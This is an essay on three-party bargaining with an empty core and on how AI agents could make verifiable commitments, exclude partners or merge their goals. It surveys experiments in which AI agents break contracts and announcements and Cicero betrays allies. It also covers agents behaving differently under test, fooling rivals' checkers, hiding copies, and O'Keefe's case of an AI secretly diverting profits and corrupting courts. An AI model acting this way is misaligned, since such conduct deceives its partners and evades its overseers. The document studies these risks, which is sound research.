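A promise that depends on another promise can be impossible to keep. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to beat any competitor's price by $50. No two prices satisfy both advertisements. They solve this by letting a commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the resulting action. An acceptable advertisement must therefore give a definite price in response to every advertisement the other shop could place.

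They call anything that chooses an action in this way a commitment device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer known to be flexible or tough. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, so both spouses do well to hire one. Either spouse can also do without a lawyer, since Kalai and colleagues require that players always be free to play the original game without committing.

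With a rich enough set of devices, two players can reach any outcome that gives each of them at least their threat point, including outcomes that depend on a lottery. Suppose two players get 2 each if both fight for a prize. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. They would do best to choose the winner at random and average 5 each. Each player's device can submit a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides who wins. Neither player can bias the result, because if one number is uniformly random, the fractional part of the sum is too, whatever the other number is. If one player declines to take part, the other fights, and the player who declined gets at most 2.

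Kalai and colleagues explain that the same technique works for more than two players. When one player deviates, the others jointly choose the punishment. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, a great many outcomes are then stable against deviation by any single player.

### Mediators that act for players

In 2006, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz also looked for protection against groups that deviate together. They studied mediators, reliable parties that can act for any player who authorizes them but cannot force anyone to authorize them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a mediator can offer to cooperate for both players if both authorize it, and to defect for a player who authorizes it alone. Both players then authorize it and get 4 each. A player who declines and defects gets only 1, and the two cannot both do better by declining together. An outcome is a strong mediated equilibrium if no group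 can deviate from it in a way that makes every member better off.

Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* reports two results for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and prospects. A strong mediated equilibrium exists whenever the core of the game is non-empty. Even when the core is empty, some mediator can protect an efficient outcome against deviations by groups of up to *k* players if the number of players is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*).

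Divide-the-dollar meets neither condition. Its core is empty, and protection against pairs would require the number of players, three, to be divisible by two. A game that fails the divisibility condition may still have the equilibrium, but this one does not, because any two players can decline to use the mediator and vote themselves the whole dollar.

Tennenholtz points out that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5 factorial, so any game that treats its members alike has an efficient outcome that is safe from deviations by groups of up to five. But the result gives no protection against a majority, which takes 61 members. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained software mediators but left group deviations to future work, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of players. Twenty players can form more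 than a million groups of two or more.

### Dividing the dollar with programs

Suppose each of the three players submits a program that names a division of the dollar. If at least two programs name the same division, the players receive it. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

Every division is now safe from a single player, but it would be just as safe if the players voted. If all three vote for the same division, any one who switches is outvoted. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows more generally that, in two-player games, an ordinary equilibrium survives when the players use programs that ignore each other and always take the equilibrium actions. Program equilibrium is valuable in the prisoner's dilemma because the problem there is lone defectors, whereas the problem in divide-the-dollar is that two players can act together.

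Programs make it easier for two players to exclude the third. Suppose all three players plan to submit a program that always names the equal split. Players 1 and 2 can instead submit a program that gives each of them half if both have submitted it, and otherwise names the equal split. When both submit it, they get 1/2 each and player 3 gets nothing. If player 2 backs out, player 1's program names the equal split along with the others, so player 1 still gets 1/3 and risks nothing by trusting player 2. Player 2 loses 1/6 by backing out.

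This program illustrates what the theorems leave open and does not come from the works above. The wider conclusion is also an inference. Any device must divide the dollar somehow, and some pair will receive at most 2/3. If those two may decline the device and sign their own, they can take the whole dollar. The choice among devices therefore has the same characteristic function as the original game, so its core is also empty.

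Like any binding contract, a verifiable commitment stops recontracting once a pair has signed. The instability moves to the earlier stage, when players choose their commitments. If players 1 and 2 draft a contract, player 3 can offer player 2 a draft with a larger share, player 1 can counter, and the bidding can continue until two players sign. This is likely to lead to a race to commit first, with the waste described earlier.

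Verification can also remove a reason not to desert a partner. When no deal was binding, a far-sighted player 2 turned down player 3's offer of 2/3 because it expected player 3 to leave soon afterwards. If player 3 can prove that it will never leave, player 2 accepts.

The same tools are more useful for the three firms. Verifiable commitments could give the firms contracts that they can change only by consent, even where no court would enforce them. Hyndman and Ray's result implies that such contracts would eventually lead the firms to the full gain of 5, though the firms would still compete to sign first.

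### Promises not to exclude anyone

A player could try to protect everyone by promising never to join a pair that leaves the third player out. If only player 1 makes this promise, only players 2 and 3 can still form such a pair. They take half each, and player 1 gets nothing. A perfectly verifiable promise leaves player 1 worse off, because the other two no longer have to worry that player 1 will tempt one of them away.

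Two such promises would be enough to rule out exclusion, since every pair of the three players would include at least one who had promised. Player 1 could therefore make a promise that takes effect only if another player makes it too, which would remove the risk of being the only one to give something up. But any two players who can make this promise together can also sign for half the dollar each, and they will prefer to do that if they care only about their own shares.

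The promise would also need to specify a minimum share, because a pair could otherwise comply by giving the third player one cent. If the minimum is 1/3, only the equal split satisfies it, and two players who might have had 1/2 each must both give up 1/6.

### Signing at the same moment

Pairs could not form their own agreements if everyone had to commit at once without talking first. Suppose each player submits one contract, and a contract takes effect only if everyone it names has submitted the same one. If all three submit a contract that splits the dollar equally, no player gains by submitting something else, because a contract between two players needs both of them to submit it. The players would also have reason to prefer this to choosing partners blindly. If each picked one of the other two at random and submitted an even split with that player, some pair would match three times out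 of four, so each player would average 1/4 of the dollar instead of 1/3.

But many unequal three-way contracts would be just as stable, so the players need a way to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues write that parties are unlikely to sign the same contract unless they can talk, in which case they are fairly likely to. However, if all three can talk, two of them can also agree privately to submit a contract for themselves.

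Research on program games has the same gap. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that researchers have focused on which equilibria exist and paid less attention to what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. Even programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves fail to cooperate if the players choose different program texts.

Cryptography can make signing effectively simultaneous. Each agent first publishes a digest of its contract, a short code calculated from the text, and reveals the contract only after all the digests are public. The other agents would catch an agent that changed its contract after seeing theirs, because the new text would not match the digest it had published. But the method cannot stop two agents from telling each other their plans beforehand.

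### Committing before anyone knows who will be excluded

The players would have a better reason to choose an equal division if they committed before they could tell which pair was likely to form. Suppose a thousand agents will later meet at random in groups of three, with a dollar to divide each time. An agent that expected to be left out as often as anyone else would favor a rule requiring every group to divide the dollar equally, because it would then avoid the risk of getting nothing and the need to race to sign.

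But agents must not be able to tell in advance who their likely partners are. Tennenholtz's short program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If a group of three contains two copies of one AI model and one of another, the two copies are an obvious pair. If one model is much more common than the others, its owners can expect to gain from a rule that favors copies, so they have little reason to accept equal division. Companies would have to make the early commitment before they knew whose models would be common, or the commitment would have to ignore which model each agent used.

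The thousand agents can also split into groups before the rule takes effect. If 600 of them agree to exclude the other 400 whenever two of the 600 meet one outsider, they gain an advantage over agents that follow the equal rule. Larger numbers help solve the problem of choosing the initial commitment only if no group knows enough about its future position to prefer a rule of its own.

### Who imposes the first commitment?

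An outside party could settle the matter by deciding which commitments are valid. Courts might refuse to recognize any contract for the dollar without all three signatures, or developers might build the same rule into every agent. This rule prevents any player from being excluded, but the players must still agree on how to divide the dollar.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, stefan.torges (2021) argues that people cannot safely leave the prevention of bargaining failures to AI systems, even aligned ones, and that developers may be better placed to prevent them. Developers could agree in advance to build compatible systems that avoid costly conflict. But with three developers, two could make their systems compatible with each other and hostile to the third, so the agreement between developers may also have an empty core.

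Xiong (2018) proves in a preliminary paper, *Commitment Design*, that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always produce an efficient outcome. Efficiency would help the three firms, but it does not settle divide-the-dollar, where every division of the whole prize is efficient. The result also depends on having a designer. Kalai and colleagues ask whether commitment devices come from an outside entity or from the players themselves. The answer matters a great deal when the core is empty, because players who can design their own devices can design them for pairs.

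AI systems might try to replace an outside mediator by jointly doing its job themselves. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) describes when players can reproduce a trusted mediator's advice by talking among themselves. With *n* players, of whom up to *k* might cheat together, they can do so in general only if *n* is more than 3*k*. A general guarantee therefore takes at least four players if one might cheat, and at least seven if two might cheat together. The result covers only mediators that give advice, not those that act for the players, which need control over something such as the players' money.

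### What AI systems can verify in 2026

Program equilibrium assumes that each player can read the other's program, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that most of the theory also treats this access as free. The readable code is a small part of what determines a modern AI system's behavior. Most of the rest is billions of numerical weights set through training. Researchers can identify some of what these weights do, but they cannot determine from them how a large network will act in every negotiation.

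Checking that two networks are identical is much easier than understanding either of them. Two agents could compare digests of their weights, as Tennenholtz's program compares texts. But the same network can act differently if its owner gives it other instructions, memories or tools, so the comparison has to include these too, and agents from rival companies would never match.

Alternatively, an agent can run a copy of the other agent, if that agent's owner allows it. The copy may reveal how the other agent responds to many offers, but nobody can test every offer, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Inspection can also hurt the inspected agent. For example, an agent that visibly accepts any offer above zero will receive very small offers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that simulation helps when distrust is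 the only barrier to cooperation but can also reduce welfare by making new threats possible.

#### Which model is running

A party that has inspected a model needs to know that the other side is using that model. Trusted hardware can provide evidence of this through remote attestation, in which a processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key built in by its manufacturer. The first party checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the version it inspected. This identifies the software but doesn't show what it will do. The first party must also trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip.

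Common standards for agents that deal with each other are at an early stage. *Governed Individuation* (2026) cites a draft on attestation for AI agents that Yuning Jiang and Donghui Wang submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, in November 2025. The draft was marked as work in progress. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a draft specification for agents' identities from April 2026.

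Verifiable inference aims to show that a particular answer came from a particular model, so that a provider cannot promise one model and secretly run another. *AI Identity* cites a method for open-source language models. Cryptographic proofs can in principle establish this without trust in the hardware, but for large models they require far more computation than producing the answer. Less demanding methods give weaker guarantees. Verifying one answer does not establish which model the provider will use for later ones.

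#### Checking actions instead of minds

Agents can avoid much of this difficulty by putting what they are bargaining over where neither of them controls it alone. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) describes a system in which an agent that wants to use a protected tool must supply a proof that the operation complies with a contract, and the system checks the proof before the operation runs. The system needs a formal description of what the tools can change, but no model of how the agent reasons.

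Three agents could place the dollar in such a system under a contract that releases 1/3 to each. The system would then reject any request to pay two of them half each, even if the agents had changed their minds. Of current approaches, this comes closest to a commitment that a neural network cannot break. But it covers only assets and actions that pass through the protected tools. A payment is easy to check, but checking a factory's promise to stop emitting smoke requires sensors that the factory cannot manipulate. The agents must also first agree to hand over the dollar, and two of them might prefer to place it under a contract of their own.

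#### Copies and successors

A promise built into one program doesn't automatically bind the next version. A company whose agent has promised an equal split could retrain it, replace it, or send a different agent to negotiate with player 2. Agents that rely on each other for years would have to verify every update, but a company may not want to reveal how it has changed its model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites research on tools for verifying which data a developer trained a model on. Such tools could eventually help agents check each other's updates.

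Binding an agent's owner may be more practical than binding the agent. Each owner could deposit slightly more than 1/6 of the dollar and forfeit it to the player left out if their agent abandoned the equal split. Like a penalty clause, this would protect the split. The deposit works whether the original agent, a copy or a successor breaks the agreement, provided someone can trace the breach to its owner. Deposits are much older than AI, and people could use them too.

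### Agents that break the law

Cullen O'Keefe has argued that AI agents willing to break the law would make agreements between their owners less credible. In his example, two companies consider agreeing to share the profits from advanced AI if both take minimum safety measures. Without the agreement, each has reason to hurry and neglect safety. But company X won't sign if it expects company Y's AI system to help Y avoid sharing its profits. Y's system might secretly create another agent to earn money and send it straight to Y's shareholders, so that the money never passes through Y and X can't claim its share. It might also corrupt the legal process so that no court would uphold X's valid claim.

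As the example shows, deposits and protected accounts control known assets, but a capable agent may create new ones elsewhere. O'Keefe proposes that both companies commit to using only AI systems that follow the law. A neutral third party, bound by confidentiality, would inspect each company's systems and how the company developed them. The companies would also instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding. O'Keefe accepts that such an agreement would probably have loopholes. It depends on the inspector being able to recognize a law-following system, which requires the same ability to predict a neural network's behavior.

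### Whether AI systems would find defection easier

People often keep agreements for reasons other than enforcement, such as the loyalty that held some coalitions together in Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment. A software agent built to maximize its owner's income might have no such attachment to fairness or to an existing partner. It could also compare new offers constantly and leave without embarrassment.

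AI systems might deceive each other in ways that people cannot. One agent could search for inputs that cause another agent's checking procedure to accept a hostile program as a cooperative one, much as small changes to an image can cause a classifier to mislabel it. The agent with more resources for finding such inputs would have the advantage.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Developers can train an agent to keep its promises and test it thousands of times before anyone relies on it, which they could not do with a human negotiator. More capable systems might build simpler agents specifically to make agreements, with code the other side can check completely. If trustworthy agents get better deals, owners will have a commercial reason to use them.

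These advantages depend on having partners who value reliability. In divide-the-dollar, reliability also makes an agent an ideal partner for a two-player coalition. The agent can prove to player 2 that it will honor any contract it signs before the two exclude player 3, and player 2 has no reason to ask whether it would treat player 3 fairly.

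## Experiments with artificial agents that make contracts

In at least one experiment, artificial agents used reliable contracts to shut out a third party. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trained three agents to compete for a prize of 1. Most later studies don't test an empty core, because they involve only two agents or tasks in which everyone can gain together.

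### Three learners and one prize

In Hughes and colleagues' Gifting game, each player starts with five chips of their own color. On every turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When the chips run out, whoever has received the most wins the prize, and players who tie for first share it. Any two players can take the whole prize by giving chips only to each other, so the game resembles divide-the-dollar.

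Here, however, a pair needs several turns to carry out its deal, so whoever gives first has to trust the other. The agents learned by trial and error which actions earned them the most. Without contracts, they did not become trustworthy partners, and they soon threw every chip away and tied. When the researchers replaced one agent with a trustworthy partner, a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give chips, and the two shared the prize.

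Hughes and colleagues then added contracts. On every turn, each agent could offer a contract by naming a partner and the action each of them would take. If two agents' offers matched, the game allowed them to take only the agreed actions.

| Agents in the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Three without contracts | 1/3 each |
| Two with contracts, one without | 1/2 each for the two, nothing for the third |
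| Three with contracts | Rewards fluctuate as agents compete for a place in the winning pair |
| Three with contracts backed by a fine | At first 1/3 each, later 1/2 each for two and nothing for the third |

In the version with fines, an agent had six turns to keep its promise and lost 1 point if it failed. Agents could also avoid the fine by signing nothing, so the researchers had to push them to offer contracts during training.

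Distrust had protected the third agent, and enforcing contracts removed that protection. Hughes and colleagues compare the extra exchange of chips to a rise in economic output, though they warn that their model is only a toy. But the prize is always 1, so the contracts only moved a third of it from one agent to the other two, with no gain for the three as a group.

A simpler game helps explain why the agents needed contracts. Three players each pick one of two actions, and a player who picks differently from the other two gets nothing. If player 3 always picks the same action, players 1 and 2 can take half each by both picking the other one, but either would get nothing by switching alone. Simulated learners ended up with 1/3 each unless they started out cooperating perfectly. Each learner adjusted its behavior separately, but two players have to change together to block a division. Agents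 that learn this way might therefore keep a division even when the core is empty.

The rewards in the Gifting game fluctuated as agents changed their behavior over many games of training. This is not quite endless recontracting, in which agents drop one deal for another within a negotiation. Also, each contract could bind only two agents, so no agent could propose a three-way agreement.

### Broken contracts in Diplomacy

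In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe and need each other's help to make progress. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, let pairs of agents make contracts about their next turn. Some contracts barred the two agents from attacking each other, and others fixed every move both would make. The agents simulated what might happen under different contracts to find deals that were good for both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

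The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. One type of agent assumed that its partners would keep their promises and chose its own best move regardless of what it had promised. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Punishment greatly reduced this advantage. Some agents stopped dealing with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others also chose moves that hurt the offender's chances of winning. When these agents were in the majority, they won more often than contract-breakers.

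Kramár and colleagues had programmed the agents to punish, rather than having them learn to do so. They then tuned a contract-breaker to play against six punishers. It broke a contract only when it stood to gain enough and its opponents were too weak to retaliate. The most successful version kept at least 99.7 per cent of its contracts and won only 1 to 2 per cent more often than the punishers. In games where it broke a contract, it waited on average until about four-fifths of the way through.

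The experiments give limited support to the idea that the risk of a damaged reputation can hold agreements together. Agents punished only those that had broken a contract with them, so a contract-breaker could still find partners elsewhere, such as the player left out in divide-the-dollar. Punishing also left the punishers worse off, and Kramár and colleagues found that they had some incentive to stop. Because each contract covered a single turn, the results are better evidence about broken promises than about how long alliances last.

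People have faced the same problem when playing against AI. Meta built a system called Cicero to play Diplomacy with people and tried to make it honest. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that examined records of Cicero's games, found that it betrayed its allies once the alliances no longer helped it win.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, who both worked on the theory of the core, helped design another game of alliances and betrayal, the four-player So Long Sucker. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) describes agents trained to play it but focuses on whether they learned legal moves and some strategy.

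### Three language models vote

Recent experiments mostly use large language models, which can negotiate in ordinary language without special training for each game. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closest to the majority bargaining of earlier sections. Three copies of a model each represented a group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One copy chose a plan from a fixed menu, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

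GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had two versions, so there were 24 final votes under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 plans passed, and every one left some group worse off than under the fallback. Under unanimity, two passed, and both made all three groups better off.

Requiring everyone's consent therefore protected the third group, but usually by preventing any agreement. Every menu contained a plan that would have benefited all three groups, yet under this rule the proposers put such a plan to a final vote only twice.

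Ali looked for the reason in 60 further games under unanimity, using the model Qwen3-Next-80B. The table shows the payoffs in one of them.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second group's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group's representative voted against the offer, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer's group got 41, whereas the other compromise would have given it 57.

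In all 60 games, the representative whose group stood to lose had asked for a plan that benefited everyone. Proposers offered such a plan only six times. When Ali also showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, they offered one 31 times, although they could have worked out these numbers from the payoffs they already had. The models failed in choosing what to propose, since voters approved every plan that helped all three groups, and the representative of the group that would have lost rejected every other plan.

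Ali's experiment shows who loses under majority rule, but it cannot show recontracting because each game allowed only one final offer. Even with more offers, the menu in the table would not produce a cycle. The proposer's group and the third group both prefer the proposer's offer to every alternative, so a majority would never replace it. A test of recontracting would need a menu in which every plan loses to another in a majority vote, or payoffs that the groups could redivide.

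### Contracts that raise everyone's payoff

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in games where each player does better by not cooperating but everyone gains if all cooperate. In the basic games, the models consistently chose not to cooperate. The study then added repeated play, records of past behavior, mediators that could act for the players, or contracts that set payments between them. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners kept changing, as they would during recontracting.

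Three of the four games had only two players, and two players who gain by working together always have a stable division. The other game had three players, but its core was not empty. Each player gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. A pair gains nothing by cooperating without the third player, whereas all three gain 0.5 each by cooperating, so no pair can offer its members a better deal than a three-way contract.

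Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied two copies of a model crossing a board of colored squares. Each spent colored chips to move and often needed chips that the other held. They could promise to spend chips on some of each other's moves, but nobody enforced the promises. Across six models, the agents failed to keep an average of 32 per cent of their promises, ranging from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

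When the agents could first negotiate a contract that the game carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. Ordinary-language contracts, which another model interpreted during play, were less successful. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with automatic contracts. Agents with an ordinary-language contract made fewer further trades, often because they assumed the contract already covered what they needed.

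On some boards, one agent could complete its route without help, which should have strengthened its bargaining position. But automatic contracts mainly helped the weaker agent, whose average reward rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger agent had no significant gain. In divide-the-dollar, recontracting depends on players using better offers from elsewhere, so agents that overlook such advantages might change partners less often. But when the contracts instead transferred points between the agents, the terms were often very unequal.

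Enforcement matters because language models often break contracts that they could easily keep. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, found that agents frequently broke such contracts for extra profit. The agents agreed on efficient contracts when there was little uncertainty about the future, but often did worse than simple rules of thumb when there was a lot.

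### Promises in larger groups

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play games in groups of five for ten rounds. Before each round, the agents announced what they would do, but could then do something else. How often they kept their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the lowest effort in the group determined the reward, but broke 62 per cent of them in a game where somebody had to volunteer to accept a loss. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10 and almost 99 per cent of its announcements, depending on the game.

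Agents that broke their announcements did not always hurt the others. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal. The Llama agents usually announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one, and all five did better than if everyone had ordered an expensive meal.

Groups that mixed different models had a more lasting problem, because some models treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. This made payoffs differ from the start, and the differences persisted through all ten rounds. Such a mismatch could influence which player a coalition leaves out, but the agents in these games had no prize to divide and no way to exclude anyone.

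### Agents that read each other's programs

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that players can understand the programs they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this, using 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

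In a further experiment, pairs of agents wrote programs to play for them and revised the programs after reading each other's earlier versions. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. This is encouraging, but one prediction in eight was wrong, which is far from the certainty the theory assumes.

Formal proof can provide that certainty for small programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives proofs of the outcome for every pairing of eight programs. An AI agent found some of the proofs, and a computer checked all of them. Both studies match programs only in pairs, so neither tests whether two programs would join forces against a third.

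### Groups with nothing to divide

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), language models sort themselves into groups, and each agent cares about who else is in its group. The experiment covered 2,400 episodes with three models. A prompt that led the agents through five steps of reasoning made the groups more stable. But the analysis focuses on whether a single agent would want to leave, so a group that counts as stable might still break up if two agents could leave together. The agents also had no prize to share. The paper calls research on how language models form coalitions "conspicuously absent from the literature".

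### The missing experiment

None of these studies has people and AI agents play the same empty-core game, both with and without binding agreements. Researchers could start from Tremewan and Vanberg's experiment, in which three people divided 12 points per second and could leave any agreement at will. They could add human groups whose agreements change only with every signatory's consent, then run both versions with AI agents.

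When agreements are not binding, the main questions are how often players change partners and how long each goes without a share. When agreements are binding, theory predicts that the first two players to sign will keep everything. If AI agents instead split equally three ways, that would be evidence that the models value fairness or dislike risk. If they split equally only when agreements are not binding, fear of losing a partner would be a better explanation.

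A version based on the three-firm example could also measure waste if the clock kept running while the players negotiated. Other groups could play a game in which all three together gain 7 instead of 5. That game has a non-empty core, so differences between the two games would show how much the empty core matters. Software can make thousands of offers while a person considers one, so the researchers would need to count offers as well as seconds.

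Groups of AI agents may reach less equal outcomes than groups of people. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports an experiment in which three people bargained by majority rule for up to three rounds. If everyone knows who will propose in each round, backward reasoning shows that the first proposer should get the whole prize. In the last round, the third proposer would give the first proposer nothing. The first would therefore accept nothing in the second round, which would let the second proposer take everything. The third, expecting nothing from the second round, should accept nothing in the first. In the experiment, outcomes became more equal as the game became more complex, apparently because proposers found it harder to identify and exploit a weak partner. An AI agent could make this calculation easily, though Ali's proposers missed simpler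 ones.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics in people's and language models' messages within one game of alliances, and examines how these tactics relate to success. The missing experiment would also need to vary which agents play together, because Ali used three copies of one model and Wyse and colleagues used two. Groups with two copies of one model and one of another would show whether the copies tend to leave the other agent out.

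## Merging the goals of AI systems

The agents in these experiments stayed separate after making their deals, and many of them broke their promises. AI systems might avoid this by merging. Two systems could jointly build a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, hand it everything they control, and shut themselves down. People have discussed the idea in online forums since about 2009. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who was among the first to propose it, thinks AI systems will probably be able to coordinate this way far more easily than people can, and in larger numbers.

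### Why a merger binds more tightly than a contract

Someone who signs a contract keeps their own interests and usually some resources, so they may look for a loophole, hide assets or pay the penalty. After a merger, the original systems no longer exist. If players 1 and 2 have merged, player 3 can't lure either one away with an offer of 2/3 of the dollar. The merged system has no reason to abandon the compromise, because carrying it out is its own goal.

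The parties also give up the chance to correct a mistake. Firms with a binding contract can change it if they all consent, but after AI systems merge, none of the original parties remains to consent. A successor built around a bad compromise would normally resist changes to its goal, since a system with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one.

The merger depends on a complete handover to the successor. A system that kept a hidden copy of itself could benefit from the successor's work while still pursuing its own goal, so each side would have to check the other's code and resources first. If companies own the two systems, those companies will still exist after the merger and will have the same reasons to break a deal as before.

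### Why a weighted sum?

The usual proposal is for the successor to maximize a weighted sum of the original goals. The argument for this comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Nascimento (2025) restates in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*. Suppose each system has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and prefers whichever option has the highest utility on average. Suppose the successor chooses in the same way, and that it never ranks one option below another that all the original systems consider no better. Its utility function must then have the form

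*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *b*,

where the weights *w* are zero or more and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to its choices.

*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* has an example that helps explain why the successor's utility must be a weighted sum of the two systems' utilities. In this example, (2, 0) means an outcome that gives the first system a utility of 2 and the second a utility of 0. A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each system 1 on average. Both are therefore indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome of (1, 1), so the successor must be indifferent too. The successor values the toss at the average of its two outcomes, so its utility for (1, 1) must be exactly halfway between its utilities for (2, 0) and (0, 2). The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, and only a weighted sum satisfies all these requirements.

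A successor that maximized anything other than a weighted sum of its makers' utility functions would sometimes turn down an option that they all preferred, which gives them a reason not to build it. The theorem still holds approximately when its assumptions are slightly violated. Nascimento proves that if the successor never ranks a unanimously preferred option more than *ε* below the alternative on its own utility scale, its utility function is always within *ε*/2 of some weighted sum.

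The theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, so the parties have to bargain over them.

### Sharing a dollar inside a merger

When two AI systems merge, how the successor spends its resources depends on the shape of the original goals as well as on the weight given to each.

If each system's utility is the logarithm of the amount spent on its goal, each extra cent matters less as spending rises. When the successor spends *x* on a goal with weight *w*, extra spending adds value at the rate *w*/*x*. The successor does best when this rate is the same for both goals, so it spends on them in proportion to their weights.

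If utility is linear, so that each cent is worth as much as the last, the successor always gains by moving money to the goal with the larger weight.

| Weights | Shares with logarithmic utility | Shares with linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | Any division is equally good |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 1 and 0 |

Equal weights give little protection in the linear case. If a dollar buys 1 per cent more progress on the second goal than on the first, the successor will spend everything on the second.

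Dai noticed a similar problem with goals that are all or nothing. One system wants at least 60 per cent of the universe made into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent made into staples. They can't both succeed, and a war might leave both with nothing. But a successor that added their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other system would refuse to merge.

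A lottery solves both problems. In one forum proposal, the parties bargain over probabilities and then draw the actual weights at random. Its example of a game that needs this step is divide-the-dollar. To a system with linear utility, an even chance of the whole dollar is worth as much as half of it for certain. The systems would have to hand over their resources before the draw, because the loser would otherwise have a reason to back out.

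Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead suggests altering the goals very slightly so that the set of efficient outcomes has a curved edge. If each goal had slightly diminishing returns to resources, a successor with equal weights and equal costs would split the dollar evenly.

### Who merges with whom?

With three systems, any two can merge and leave the third out. If a majority can take the dollar, two systems with logarithmic utility can build a successor that weights their goals equally and spends half the dollar on each. Two systems with linear utility can toss a coin for the whole dollar. In both cases, the two systems do better than in an equal three-way merger.

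Unequal three-way mergers are no more stable than equal ones, because two of the systems could always do better by merging without the third. Choosing partners and weights is therefore a coalition game with an empty core, as is choosing commitment devices. A merger ends recontracting among its members but doesn't stop them from bidding for partners beforehand.

The ability to merge can even make exclusion more likely. Suppose four equally strong systems have 25 cents each, and any majority can take everything from the others. Three of them could seize the fourth's share, but two of those three could then expel the third. The last two would be safe, since neither is a majority alone. If each of the three is equally likely to be expelled, each has a two-in-three chance of ending up with 50 cents and otherwise gets nothing. A system as cautious as the player in the earlier square-root example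 would value this gamble at only 22 cents, so it would rather keep its 25. If the three can merge, none of them risks being expelled later, so each can count on 33 cents and gains by excluding the fourth.

In the three-firm example, merging may slightly weaken A and B's position against C. When A and B had a contract that nobody could change without their consent, each of the three firms could expect a third of the extra 1 that C's cooperation would add. If A and B merge, only two parties bargain, and C can expect half of the extra 1 if both are equally likely to make the next proposal. A and B would then have 4.5 between them instead of about 4.67, unless the merged firm could make proposals twice as often as C.

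### When a merger of everyone is stable

The core can be non-empty, for example when all three systems together gain at least one and a half times as much as any pair could. The three firms do not meet this condition. AI systems with complementary skills or knowledge might, but systems competing over a fixed stock of resources would not, because the third member adds nothing to what a pair could gain.

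#### Costly conflict

The third system could also fight back. Suppose two systems can take the dollar only by fighting the third, and the fight destroys a fraction *c* of it. The pair is then worth 1 − *c*, so the core is non-empty when

1 ≥ (3/2)(1 − *c*), or *c* ≥ 1/3.

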